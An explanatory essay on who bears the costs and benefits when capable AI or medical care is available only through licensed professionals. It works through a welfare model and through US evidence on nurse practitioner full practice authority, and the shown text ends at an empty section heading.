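# Who pays and who gains when capable AI is available only through professionals

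## What happens when a capability is allowed only through a professional?

Most countries reserve some kinds of advice and treatment for licensed professionals. Only a doctor or another authorised clinician may write a prescription, and in most courts only a lawyer may speak for somebody else. The usual justification is that the public cannot tell a good practitioner from a dangerous one. Economists have argued for more than sixty years about what this protection costs and who pays for it. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to diagnose an illness or explain a clause in a lease, but some laws and company policies restrict such uses to professionals or approved organisations.

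Suppose someone notices a spreading rash at eleven at night. A capable chatbot could use a photograph and a few answers about fever and new medicines to give a likely diagnosis and an opinion on whether the rash can wait. But a rule allows only clinicians to use the chatbot for diagnosis. The local clinic opens at eight and has no free appointment until Thursday. The emergency department is open but expensive. The person may pay for the emergency department, wait for Thursday, search the web, ring a relative, or put on some cream and go to bed. The rule's effect on this person depends at least as much on which of these they do as on how good the chatbot is.

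Members of the public have *direct access* to a capability when they can use it without going through a professional or vetted organisation. An *access restriction* is any law, liability rule or company policy that closes or narrows direct access. A legislature may forbid AI diagnosis. Courts may hold developers liable for wrong diagnoses, so that developers disable the function themselves. Or a company may choose *restricted release*, offering a strong model or capability only to users it has vetted. The *intermediary* is the licensed professional or approved organisation that people must then go through to use the capability. The *fallback* is what a person does when direct access closes: see a professional, use a poorer source, or go without.

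The last basic term, *incidence*, comes from the study of taxes and means how the costs and benefits of a rule are divided between groups, whichever group the rule mentions. A landlord who pays a property tax may recover it through the rent, in which case part of the incidence is on the tenant. Licensing also has an incidence. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some American states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduces the value of trade in an occupation's services by about 12 per cent, and that workers bear about 70 per cent of this loss and consumers 30. Workers' wages rise, but the increase covers only about 60 per cent of the cost of the training required for the licence. Where the law exempts people already in the trade, only later entrants pay that cost.

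### Two American experiments and how to read them

American states have often changed their rules about intermediaries in health care, leaving a long record to study. Some of these rules concern the *nurse practitioner* (NP), a registered nurse with graduate training who can diagnose, order tests and prescribe. An NP's *scope of practice* is the list of tasks the licence allows and the supervision it requires. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* (Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues, 2022) describes physician oversight that ranges from providing a service jointly to reviewing an NP's decisions from time to time. Depending on the state, an NP may need a physician's involvement to prescribe, order tests or admit a patient to hospital. Some states require a *collaborative practice agreement*, a contract with a physician, before an NP may practise at all. An NP who wants to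 open a clinic alone must then find a willing physician and bear the cost of the arrangement. Such rules make the physician a second intermediary between the patient and care.

*Full practice authority* is the legal right of NPs to practise and prescribe without a physician's supervision or agreement. The profession's own association, the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP), sorts states into three groups on its *State Practice Environment* page. "Full practice" states let NPs evaluate, diagnose, test and treat under the authority of the board of nursing alone. "Reduced" states require a career-long collaborative agreement or limit the setting of some part of the work. "Restricted" states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) uses AANP's data to list 27 full-practice states plus Washington,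 D.C., 12 reduced states and 11 restricted states, among them California, Texas and Florida.

States don't fit into categories as neatly as a coloured map suggests. The map shows Illinois as a reduced state, but Dillender and colleagues treat it as having adopted full authority in 2018, with a delay of a year and a half while officials wrote the detailed rules. New Jersey suspended its physician agreements in the spring of 2020 as a pandemic measure. They came back on 2 April 2026, according to *APRN Legislative Updates*, a presentation by Livanos (2026) to a meeting of nursing regulators. A new state law then offered independence to advanced practice nurses, the wider group that includes NPs, if they have 5,000 hours of experience and work in primary or behavioural health care.

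Telehealth, meaning care by video, telephone or message, faces a different barrier because American states license clinicians separately, and clinicians generally need a licence from the state where the patient is at the time. A dermatologist in Philadelphia may see a New Jersey patient who comes to the office, but generally needs a New Jersey licence to examine the same patient's rash by video while the patient is at home. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many states issued temporary *licensure waivers* that let clinicians treat patients in states where they held no licence. Two lasting arrangements also make it easier to treat patients across state lines. The *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*, an agreement between states, helps physicians licensed in one member state get licences in others more quickly, though they still need a licence for each state. Under *universal licence recognition*,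 a state accepts qualifying licences from any other state.

To learn what such changes did, researchers mostly rely on *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in places that altered a rule with the change in places that did not. Imagine that state A grants NPs full practice authority in 2016 and its neighbour, state B, does not. The outcome of interest is *preventable hospitalisations*, stays that good outpatient care would usually have avoided. Between 2014 and 2018 the rate in A falls from 50 to 44 per thousand older residents. In B it falls from 48 to 46. Looking at A alone, one would credit the reform with the whole fall of 6. But B improved by 2 with no reform, so the estimate is

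(44 − 50) − (46 − 48) = −4.

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the states, such as A's worse starting point, and anything that affected both equally. It cannot remove the effect of an event that happened only in A in those years, such as an expansion of public insurance. The estimate therefore assumes that without the reform A would have changed as B did, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually check whether the two states had similar trends before the reform, which helps but does not prove the assumption.

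When Dillender and colleagues applied the method to job advertisements for nurse practitioners, they saw a response only from the second year after a state changed its law, so a shorter study would have missed it. Kleiner and Soltas need a stronger assumption, because they mainly compare places with different rules instead of following a change over time. They have to assume, for example, it is arbitrary that Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not.

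### Why keep an intermediary?

The oldest argument starts from the buyer's ignorance. A *credence good* is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the idea to a 1973 article by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who had car repairs in mind. The customer can see whether the car runs, but not whether it needed a new part or, in many cases, whether the mechanic fitted one. Similarly, a patient whose rash fades after a week of ointment does not know whether the ointment cured it, whether a cheaper one would have worked, or whether the rash would have gone away anyway.

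Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, built a general account of medicine on this difficulty. People learn which bread they like by buying it often, but few have enough severe illnesses to learn which doctor is good. The physician also knows far more than the patient about what a treatment will do, and both know this. Patients cannot shop for the missing knowledge as they would for other goods, because anyone able to work out what a piece of medical information was worth would already have it. Arrow thought society adopted strict entry requirements to reduce patients' uncertainty about what they are buying. He was less convinced by the rival explanation that the profession restricts entry to raise its own income. Physicians may well want the restriction, he wrote, but the public pressure behind it must have deeper causes.

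Buyers' ignorance can also damage the market as a whole. If buyers cannot tell good service from bad, they will pay only what average service is worth. Sellers of better service then earn too little and leave, which lowers the average quality and then the price. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that quality generally declines this way in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard improves welfare in some cases. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that quality declines, but he made a different assumption about what suppliers give up to enter the market and found that a minimum standard might help or harm. Buyers' ignorance alone is therefore not enough to justify requiring a licence.

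Arrow's patients know that they are ignorant, but a second argument concerns people who misjudge how good the advice is. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of householders who underrate the value of training and so hire a handyman for work that needs an electrician. The worry applies readily to chatbots, because their wrong answers may be as fluent as their right ones. Our patient with the rash may read "contact dermatitis", feel reassured and go to sleep during a serious reaction to a new drug. When people overrate poor advice, the fact that they chose it freely is no evidence that it helped them.

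The third argument is that incompetent work can harm people outside the transaction. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, opposed medical licensing altogether, but he accepted this as the main argument for it with any force for someone of his liberal principles. He thought harm to the patient alone was a matter between patient and physician, but a physician's mistake could also start an epidemic and harm people who had agreed to nothing. The argument also applies outside medicine. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) mentions careless audits that suit the company paying for them but mislead its creditors and investors.

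### What the protection costs

As Arrow plainly said, restricting entry reduces supply and raises prices. He added two effects that matter more here. First, licensing removes the lower grades of care, whereas an ordinary market would offer many grades at different prices to suit different tastes and incomes. Second, it excludes what he called imperfect substitutes for physicians. Because the law reserves everything known as medical practice for physicians, they spend costly hours on tasks that need only a fraction of their training. He mentioned a remedy, licences that cover only some medical activities, but expected them to be much harder to enforce. The NP's licence is roughly of this kind.

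Friedman described a meeting of lawyers on admission standards where somebody asked whether it would not be absurd for the car industry to insist that nobody drive anything below the standard of a Cadillac. A member of the audience agreed with the comparison and said the country could accept only Cadillac lawyers. Friedman thought physicians reasoned the same way, demanding only first-rate practitioners "even if this means that some people get no medical service". He also saw that an average based only on patients who received care overstates how well people are served, because it leaves out those who received none.

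Licensing can also protect the income of people already in the profession. Barbers care intensely about the rules for barbering and their customers hardly care at all, so barbers are the ones who lobby the legislature. Friedman cited a survey by the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of practitioners in the occupation they licensed. Leland concluded, using a different argument, that a profession that sets its own minimum standard is likely to set it too high. Neither argument assumes bad faith, and Friedman accepted that most physicians sincerely believed they were defending quality.

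Friedman distinguished three levels of control. Under registration, practitioners must join a list that is open to anyone. Under certification, anyone may practise, but only those who pass a test may use a protected title, such as certified public accountant. Under licensing, nobody may practise without permission. He argued that certification could replace licensing because it meets nearly every complaint about ignorance, giving people the information and leaving them the choice. Arrow listed much the same options and thought the choice between them should depend on how hard it is for people to choose unaided and how harmful a mistake would be. They disagreed less about the economics than about patients. Friedman trusted patients to use a certificate sensibly, while Arrow doubted that the public would tolerate the results.

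Another criticism is that prices already reflect the risk of getting a charlatan. In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), the finance scholar Jonathan Berk argues that the presence of charlatans lowers prices in a market, while standards that force them out weaken competition and raise prices. A lower price compensates people who know roughly how many charlatans there are, but it does little for someone who assumes every answer is good. The price of a free chatbot also can't fall any further to compensate its users.

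Carolyn Cox and Susan Foster, reviewing the field for the Federal Trade Commission in 1990, found that licensing can protect health and safety but frequently raises prices, and that many restrictions do not appear to improve quality. The OECD likewise found no strong evidence of better quality, though it warned that quality is hard to measure and that extra training may matter only in rare, difficult cases. These findings may not carry over to medicine and law. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about physicians and lawyers, because every state licenses both. When they extrapolate from the occupations they could study, licensing appears to raise welfare in those that every state licenses. They also assume that consumers make no mistakes and that third parties are not harmed. Consumer mistakes and third-party harm are two of the three arguments for an intermediary,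 and the two that matter most for a chatbot, so the best general estimate of the cost of licensing is little help in judging whether those arguments hold.

The argument from ignorance is also weak because a patient who cannot judge a chatbot's advice often cannot judge a doctor's either, and the doctor may earn more from one answer than from another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer divide the possible abuses into undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family, which suggests that people who know more agree to less surgery. Going through a professional protects patients from some errors but exposes them to others, and a tool that helped patients check a diagnosis might reduce both kinds.

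*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) gives the classic result on how licensing divides gains among consumers. Licensing raises practitioners' training, which increases the supply of good service. Consumers who value quality highly tend to gain from this, and those who value it little tend to lose. Certification tends to have the same effect. The consumers who lose may still care about their health, because in a market people with little money also "value" quality less, in the sense that they can pay less for it.

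### A simple model

A few invented numbers show how these arguments fit together. Let V_AI be what direct use of AI is worth to a person: the benefit minus the expected harm, both in dollars. Let V_pro be what a professional's help is worth, and let c_g be what it costs a member of group g in money and time. If direct access closes, the person sees a professional when V_pro is greater than c_g, and otherwise goes without, which counts as zero. For someone who used AI directly, the restriction therefore changes welfare by

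max(V_pro − c_g, 0) − V_AI.

The first term is the value of the fallback and the second is what the person gives up.

Suppose two people have the same rash, and a clinician's help is worth $80 to each of them. The insured person would pay a $20 charge and lose time worth $30, so a visit would cost $50 in total. This person's fallback is to make the visit, for a net benefit of $30. The uninsured person would pay the full $140 fee and lose the same time, for a total of $170. A visit would leave this person $90 worse off, so they stay at home, and their fallback is worth $0.

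Suppose the chatbot is fairly good, with a benefit of 60 and an expected harm of 20, so that V_AI is 40. Under the restriction, the insured person loses 10 (30 − 40) and the uninsured person loses 40 (0 − 40). Now suppose the expected harm is 80 and users do not see it. They still believe the chatbot is worth using, but V_AI is −20. The insured person gains 50 from the restriction, 20 from avoiding bad advice and 30 from the visit. The uninsured person gains only the 20. The table adds an intermediate case in which users also underestimate the harm.

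| Expected harm from direct use | V_AI | Effect on insured person | Effect on uninsured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | −10 | −40 |
| 45 | 15 | +15 | −15 |
| 80 | −20 | +50 | +20 |

The person without an affordable fallback does worse by 30 in every row. Both people give up the same V_AI, so the gap between them is the difference between their fallbacks. A better or worse chatbot changes both results equally and leaves the gap at 30. Only a change in the fallback, such as a cheaper visit or a free clinic, closes it.

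When the benefit is 60, the insured person gains from the rule if the expected harm exceeds 30, but the uninsured person gains only if it exceeds 60. Between those figures, the rule helps the insured person and hurts the uninsured one. Averaging the two would hide this difference, because the average in the middle row is exactly zero.

In the model, a person who judges the harm correctly uses AI only when it beats the fallback, so taking it away can never make that person better off. The insured person in the first row, for example, was right to choose the chatbot because 40 is more than 30. Every gain in the table comes from people who misjudge what they are getting. Anyone defending a restriction for users' own sake must therefore show that users misjudge, and by how much. Showing that the advice is sometimes wrong is not enough, because the expected harm in the first row already accounts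 for that.

The ranking could change if either of two assumptions is wrong. The first is that AI is worth the same to both people. If uninsured users are worse at spotting bad answers, or have illnesses that make bad answers more dangerous, they have more to gain from a restriction. If the insured person's expected harm stays at 20 and the uninsured person's rises above 50, the uninsured person does better under the restriction than the insured person. The second assumption is that going without is worth zero. Many people would turn to a poorer source instead. If a web search is worth 15 to the uninsured person, the loss in the first row shrinks from 40 to 25. If the poorer source is a forum whose advice is worth −30, and the person trusts it, the restriction leaves that person 10 worse off even in the last row.

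### Adding the other parties

The insured person pays only 20 dollars of the 140-dollar fee, and an insurer pays the other 120. Suppose the visit costs the clinician 100 dollars to provide, leaving 40 as income above cost. In the first row, the patient loses 10, the insurer loses 120 and the clinician gains 40, for a combined loss of 90. In the last row, the patient gains 50 and the other two amounts stay the same, so the combined loss is 30. The insurer will try to recover its 120 dollars through premiums, so much of that cost ends up with other policyholders. Other fees would give different totals, but counting only patients' gains and losses leaves out the largest payment in the example, the insurer's 120 dollars.

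More visits also mean longer queues. Clinicians take years to train, so if a restriction sends many former AI users to the clinic, c_g rises for everyone, and some people who could barely manage a visit before no longer can. Weighing these gains and losses is partly an ethical question. A dollar lost by the uninsured person may matter more than a dollar gained by the clinician, and Arrow stated explicitly that such comparisons are value judgements.

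Counting harm to third parties can turn the combined loss into a gain. Suppose the rash is infectious, the chatbot misses it, and the expected harm to other people is 50. A clinician who catches the infection prevents that harm, which turns the combined loss of 30 in the last row into a gain of 20. This happens only if the patient sees the clinician. The rule leaves the uninsured person with only a tube of cream, and they remain as infectious as before.

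## Which patients gained when nurse practitioners no longer needed a physician?

Under full practice authority, patients still need a clinician to examine them and write the prescription, so they do not have direct access to treatment. Suppose it lets an NP open a clinic near the two people with the rash, which cuts the time cost of a visit from $30 to $10 without changing the fee. The insured person's total cost falls from $50 to $30. The uninsured person's falls from $170 to $150, still far more than the $80 the visit is worth, so this person still does not go.

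A third person has insurance that pays the whole fee, but no local physician will accept them as a patient. People on *Medicaid*, the American public insurance for those with low incomes, can be in this position. If the new clinic takes Medicaid, this person gets a visit that is worth $80 and takes time worth $10. On these invented figures, the privately insured person gains $20, the person on Medicaid gains $70 and the uninsured person gains nothing. A reform could therefore help poor people with insurance a great deal while doing very little for people without it.

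NPs treat many patients who have trouble getting care. Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy news outlet, described an analysis of records from *Medicare*, the federal insurance for older and some disabled people, by Sadiq Patel, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues. By the end of the 2010s, a quarter of clinic patients were getting care from an NP or a physician assistant, up from 16 per cent in 2014. People with low incomes or disabilities and people in rural areas were the most likely to get their primary care this way. The report *Nurse practitioners*, on the website of Montana PBS, says that people in states with restrictive laws had less access to primary care NPs. But a rural patient in a state that never changed its law may see an NP because the nearest physician is an hour away, so to learn who gained from full practice authority, one has to look at what changed when states adopted it.

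### The sickest patients made more visits

Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, studied the effects of freeing nurse practitioners from physician oversight, using the different dates at which states made the change. Afterward, people had routine check-ups more often, and patients with conditions that respond to good outpatient care went to the emergency department less often. The researchers attribute these changes to lower administrative costs for clinicians and lower indirect costs for patients. In the conference version, they mention easier appointments and less travel, and give little weight to any growth in the number of clinicians. They also found that self-rated health improved and that there was little difference between groups, and concluded that the gains were widespread.

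Traczynski and Udalova used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews a national sample of households five times over about two years. In their working paper *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, Alexander and Schnell (2017) suspected that this sample was too small to show differences between groups. If so, the poor may have gained more or less than others without the data showing it.

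Ahn (2025), in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, used the same survey to examine whether people who were already ill responded differently. Ahn compared each of 14 states that granted full practice authority between 2011 and 2019 with states in the same region that kept their restrictions. Because more visits to NPs might lead to more diagnoses, Ahn grouped people by the chronic conditions they had before the law changed.

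People with three or more conditions made 0.29 more NP visits a year over the next four years, an increase of 46 per cent from their starting level of 0.64. Among healthier people the change was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the sicker group's new NP visits seem to have been additional care, because their visits to primary care physicians fell by only 0.02 a year on average, though they were declining by the end of the period. The true increase in NP visits may be larger, because survey respondents often report seeing a doctor when they saw an NP.

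Ahn explains the pattern with a patient who trades a clinician's skill, s, against how soon the clinician is available, a:

U(s, a) = (δs^ρ + (1 − δ)a^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here δ is the weight the patient puts on skill, and ρ, which is below 1, sets how easily one quality can make up for a lack of the other. Independence makes prompt care cheaper, which appeals most to patients with a low δ. Ahn assumes that chronic illness lowers δ, since someone with diabetes who develops influenza cannot safely wait a week. One could equally assume that the sickest patients care most about skill, and the model would then predict that they hold back. Ahn's finding rests on the visit data, and the model only offers a possible explanation for it.

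Diagnoses rose along with visits. Among people with no more than two earlier conditions, the chance of an arthritis diagnosis rose by 2.2 percentage points. Among those with three or more, diabetes diagnoses rose by 8.1 points more than among healthier people, and diagnoses of heart disease other than coronary disease rose by 4.3 points more. These figures are not very stable. Ahn's *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence*, a 2026 summary, reports increases among healthier people of 3.1 points for arthritis and 3.4 for high blood pressure, while the earlier paper reported about 0.5 for high blood pressure. Both versions report the same 0.29 extra visits, so I trust that figure more than the estimate for any one disease.

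Patients' health did not clearly improve. Among people with up to two conditions, self-rated physical health fell by 0.61 and mental health by 0.50 on a scale of 0 to 100, changes too small to matter clinically. Emergency visits rose by 0.01 to 0.02 a year, and hospital stays did not detectably change. Someone who learns that she has diabetes may rate her health lower even though it has not changed, but overdiagnosis or poor treatment could also lower the scores. The survey follows each person for at most two years, too short to show whether an early diagnosis prevented a stroke.

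Ahn also found that NPs had been 10.6 percentage points less likely than physicians to prescribe something during a visit, and that independence narrowed this gap by 4.3 points (3.9 in the 2026 summary). Drugs acting on the central nervous system, including painkillers, made up about 40 per cent of the change. NPs did not order detectably more or fewer tests. Ahn found no evidence that they followed antibiotic guidelines more closely, but few visits concerned the relevant infections. The estimated rise in antibiotics wrongly given for viral infections was 21 points, with a standard error of 14, so the true change could be zero or a serious deterioration. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) examined a separate question, whether NPs in emergency departments treat the same patients as well as physicians would.

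### Mental health improved most where psychiatrists were scarce

Alexander and Schnell used far more data than the household survey did. They studied the 18 states that let NPs prescribe without a physician between 1990 and 2014, using death records and a federal telephone survey with more than 6.5 million responses. They called a county underserved if it had fewer than one psychiatrist for every 30,000 people, and classified states by the share of their population living in such counties.

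In the telephone survey, people reported that their mental health was not good on an average of 3.36 of the past 30 days. Independent prescribing reduced this by 0.17 days, or 5 per cent. The reduction was 0.29 days in underserved states, and 0.41 days among people there with no education beyond high school, about a tenth of that group's average. That group also became 20 per cent less likely to report three or more bad weeks in the month. These effects disappear when Alexander and Schnell allow each state its own steady trend. They argue that this adjustment leaves too little variation to detect anything. That is reasonable, but it also means they cannot rule out diverging trends.

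Their results on deaths are less secure. They counted suicides together with accidental poisonings, drownings and similar deaths, because coroners often cannot tell an intended overdose from an accident. Across all counties they found no statistically significant change. In underserved counties they estimated a fall of 5.8 deaths a quarter, which they described as 11 per cent of the mean, but that mean covers all counties and big cities dominate it. Their summary figures imply that an average underserved county in a reforming state had about 75,000 people and just under five such deaths a quarter, so a fall of 5.8 is hard to believe. When they analysed death rates instead of counts, the estimated effect was in the same direction but smaller and less precise.

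Prescriptions show more clearly who used the new supply. Alexander and Schnell used pharmacy records from 2006 to 2014, when nine states changed their laws. Antidepressant prescriptions did not detectably rise across all patients, but those paid for by Medicaid rose by 0.13 a year per eligible person, more than half the previous average. In underserved counties, Medicaid prescriptions for antipsychotics rose by a third. Psychiatrists accept insurance less often than other specialists do, and they accept Medicaid least of all, while NPs are more likely than physicians to take public insurance. The people who gained seem to be like the third person with the rash, who had insurance that nobody would accept.

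Some of the extra prescribing may have been harmful. Opioid prescriptions rose by about 4 per cent overall, though Alexander and Schnell treat this figure with caution because many states were changing their opioid rules in the same years.

### Hospital stays fell, but for whom?

In a 2025 paper quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, University of Alabama law professor Benjamin McMichael found that full practice authority for nurse practitioners reduced avoidable hospital stays for diabetes and other chronic conditions, "with particularly consistent effects among privately insured patients". This fits poorly with the expectation that the poorest patients gain most, since most privately insured patients already had coverage that physicians wanted.

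A later study, McMichael's *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare* (2026), examined adult hospital discharges in more than 20 states between 2010 and 2019. Admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure clearly fell. Admissions for asthma and chronic lung disease changed less, and those for heart failure may have risen. Medicare patients followed the general pattern, but this time the largest falls were among patients on Medicaid.

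In both studies, the patients who still went into hospital stayed longer, which McMichael takes as a sign that outpatient care had improved. Suppose 100 people enter hospital: 20 are mildly ill and stay two days, and 80 are very ill and stay five. The average stay is 4.4 days. If an NP adjusts the medicines of the 20 mildly ill patients in time to keep them out of hospital, the average rises to five days. Longer stays combined with fewer admissions therefore suggest that the milder cases got care elsewhere, though longer stays would be a bad sign if admissions had held steady.

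The two findings about insurance can both be true, because a fall can be more consistent across conditions without being larger. The Medicaid result may also have another explanation. From 2014, many states opened Medicaid to more adults. If the new members were healthier than existing ones, hospital stays per member would fall even if NPs had no effect, and the fall would look like a result of the NP reform in states that made both changes around the same time. The evidence for a fall in avoidable stays for diabetes and high blood pressure is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of patients by insurance.

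### City and countryside

Rural patients seem likely to have gained the most, since they have the fewest physicians. *Supply-Side Health Policy* (McMichael, 2023) found that relaxing the rules for nurse practitioners between 2005 and 2019 led to 12 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, counting only deaths that timely health care can prevent. The reductions were larger in rural areas.

In Ahn's figures, though, the number of NPs per head rose in urban counties and fell in rural ones after the reforms. The number of NP-led clinics grew in both, but faster in urban counties. Rural patients could still have gained if the NPs already near them could do more. Alexander and Schnell mention NPs who had to move or stop practising because their supervising physician retired, moved away or died. In a town with one NP, ending that risk may matter more than attracting a second. But a law that lets NPs work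 alone does not require them to work where care is scarce, and some evidently chose to work in cities.

The savings from better diabetes care also differed by place. *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws on diabetic health care costs* (Wallace, Bhai and Hughes, 2025) found that full practice authority cut total health care costs for people with type 2 diabetes by about 20 per cent in urban areas. In rural areas, it cut diabetes patients' use of advanced medical services by about 10 per cent. The paper found no effect on primary care claims, on high readings in the standard blood sugar test, or on debridement, the removal of dead tissue from wounds such as diabetic foot ulcers.

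How much patients gained is unclear. Lower costs benefit whoever pays, which for insured patients is mostly the insurer. If NPs had saved money by catching complications early, patients would probably have had more primary care or better blood sugar, and neither appeared. Rural patients may have used fewer advanced services because fewer of them needed a specialist or because fewer reached one. The urban saving is large, but without a visible improvement in health, it is weak evidence that urban patients were better off.

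### Race and childhood

Alicia Plemmons of West Virginia University and her colleagues found that Black NPs in states with full practice authority treated 2.8 per cent more Black Medicare patients than Black NPs elsewhere, TechTarget reported. The headline of Fierce Healthcare's interview with Plemmons, *Black patients get better care when nurse practitioners have full practice authority*, goes well beyond this figure, which doesn't measure quality of care. Some of the additional patients might otherwise have seen a different clinician. States with and without full practice authority also differ in many other ways, including where their Black residents live.

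National trends do not show which patients gained from the changes in state law. According to the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), the share of Black Americans who named an NP or physician assistant as their usual source of care rose from 2 per cent in 2013 to 7 per cent in 2020. But the share also rose among white and Hispanic Americans, and the figures combine states that changed their laws with states that did not.

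The evidence on children so far comes mainly from their parents' opinions. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* used three waves of a national survey and a difference-in-differences design, and found that parents rated their children's health more highly after reform. Parents see their children every day, but they may give better ratings because appointments are easier to get, even if their children are no healthier. Researchers have also begun to look at hospital records. *Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws and Preventable Pediatric Hospitalizations* (2026) concerns children's avoidable hospital stays, and the Rural Health Research Gateway lists a project on their avoidable emergency visits that is expected to finish in August 2026.

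### Why the estimates differ

Traczynski and Udalova found fewer emergency visits and better self-rated health, while Ahn, using the same survey, found slightly more emergency visits and slightly worse self-rated health. The results differ partly because Traczynski and Udalova found the drop in visits among patients whose conditions respond to outpatient care, whereas Ahn counted all emergency visits by everyone in each group. The studies also covered different reforms, since Ahn left out every state that had changed its law before 2011.

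Researchers also disagree about which states reformed. Alexander and Schnell count a state as reformed if NPs can prescribe alone. Ahn, following McMichael, also requires that the state demand no practice agreement with a physician. Alexander and Schnell count Kentucky as reformed, although NPs there still need an agreement to prescribe controlled drugs, while Ahn counts it as never having reformed. Ahn dates Florida's full practice authority from 2020, but the AANP still places Florida in its most restrictive group. McMichael says that he and the AANP disagree about some states. If a researcher puts a reforming state in the comparison group, its patients' gains lower the estimated benefit of the reform.

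Timing creates a subtler problem, because states adopted their laws in different years and the effects may take time to build. Suppose independence adds two visits per hundred residents in its first year and two more every year after that. One state adopts it in 2015 and another in 2019. Between 2018 and 2019, visits in the later state rise from 0 to 2 above their old level, and in the earlier state from 8 to 10. A researcher who uses the earlier state for comparison gets

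(2 − 0) − (10 − 8) = 0,

although the reform is working in both. Ahn avoids most such comparisons by matching each reforming state with states that kept their restrictions, and McMichael's 2026 study uses a two-stage method designed for the same problem. Alexander and Schnell used the older approach, in which early reformers can serve as comparisons for later ones. If the benefits grew with time, their estimates are probably too small.

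Finally, the states that reformed were somewhat richer and better insured. In 2010, 83 per cent of Ahn's respondents in states that were about to reform had insurance, compared with 79 per cent in states that kept their restrictions. Average family income was about $70,000 in the reforming states and $60,500 in the restrictive ones. Patients in the restrictive states may need the additional care more, but fewer have insurance to pay for it, so Texas or Georgia might not see the same gains.

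### The evidence for each group

In the table, "moderate" means that at least one study with a credible before-and-after comparison suggests the group gained, and "weak" means that the result is indirect, unstable or has another obvious explanation.

| Group | What researchers found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | Fewer days of poor mental health among less educated people, a rough stand-in for income (Alexander and Schnell) | Moderate for mental health, weak otherwise |
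| Medicaid | More antidepressant prescriptions (Alexander and Schnell); largest falls in avoidable stays (McMichael) | Moderate for access, weak for a larger health gain than others had |
| Private insurance | Most consistent falls in avoidable stays (McMichael's 2025 paper, quoted by the Cato Institute) | Moderate |
| No insurance | No separate estimate in these studies; the reform does not remove the fee | Very weak |
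| Black patients | Black NPs treated 2.8 per cent more Black Medicare patients in full-practice states (TechTarget) | Weak |
| Rural | Larger falls in preventable deaths (McMichael), but fewer NPs per head (Ahn) | Moderate for health, weak for supply |
| Urban | Diabetics' costs down about 20 per cent (Wallace and colleagues); faster growth of NP-led clinics (Ahn) | Moderate for costs, weak for health |
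| Three or more chronic conditions | 0.29 more NP visits a year and more diagnoses (Ahn) | Moderate for access, weak for health |
| Two or fewer chronic conditions | No detectable change in NP visits; some new diagnoses (Ahn) | Weak |
| Children | Better health ratings from parents (*The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*) | Weak |

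## What protection did physician oversight provide?

Physicians' organisations oppose full practice authority mainly on safety grounds. They argue that NPs working alone treat patients less well than physicians do, and that physician oversight prevents the resulting harm. Both claims could be true, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because an NP could be less skilled than a physician and still gain nothing from a supervisor who reviews a few charts a month. The best comparison of the two professions comes from emergency departments, while malpractice records give some idea of what happened when states ended oversight.

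### A natural experiment in emergency departments

In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the federal health system for US military veterans, let its nurse practitioners (NPs) practise without supervision, regardless of state law. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments over the next three years, when 156 NPs and 1,348 physicians treated patients there.

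The departments gave NPs younger and healthier patients than they gave physicians, so the NPs' better raw figures show little about skill. NPs' patients stayed 120 minutes on average, against 175 for physicians' patients, and 0.75 per cent had a preventable hospitalisation within 30 days, against 1.39 per cent.

Chan and Chen therefore used the staff roster. Departments set their rosters months ahead, so a veteran who falls ill on a Tuesday in March cannot know whether none, one or two NPs will be working. Within the same department, season, weekday and hour, patients who came on days with more NPs were just as old and as ill as the others, but they were more likely to see an NP. Each extra NP on duty raised that chance by 18.6 percentage points. It also raised the rate of preventable hospitalisation among all patients by 0.047 points. If the roster affects patients only by changing who treats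 them, the whole increase comes from the 18.6 per cent who saw an NP because of it, and the effect on each of them is

0.047 / 0.186 ≈ 0.25 percentage points,

or one extra preventable hospitalisation for every 400 patients. This is the method of instrumental variables, and the roster is the instrument. The method would fail if, for example, NPs slowed the physicians down by asking for help. Chan and Chen looked at patients who arrived just before the NPs' shifts began and found no sign of that.

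In the 2022 version of Chan and Chen's study, seeing an NP lengthened the stay by 11 per cent, raised the cost of emergency care by 7 per cent and raised preventable hospitalisations by 20 per cent. All three figures are the same in the December 2025 revision, and the *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026. The increases in stay and cost come to 18 minutes and $66 a visit. The 20 per cent estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1 to 40 per cent given its standard error. Deaths within 30 days did not detectably change. The 2022 version ruled out a large effect on deaths, but the revision gives only the range, from 0.34 percentage points lower to 0.11 points higher against an average of 1.25 per cent, which is wide enough to include an effect that would matter.

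The 156 NPs in the 44 departments were a small sample and might have been unusual. Chan and Chen found similar results when they widened the sample to 491 NPs in 110 departments.

### Where the gap was largest

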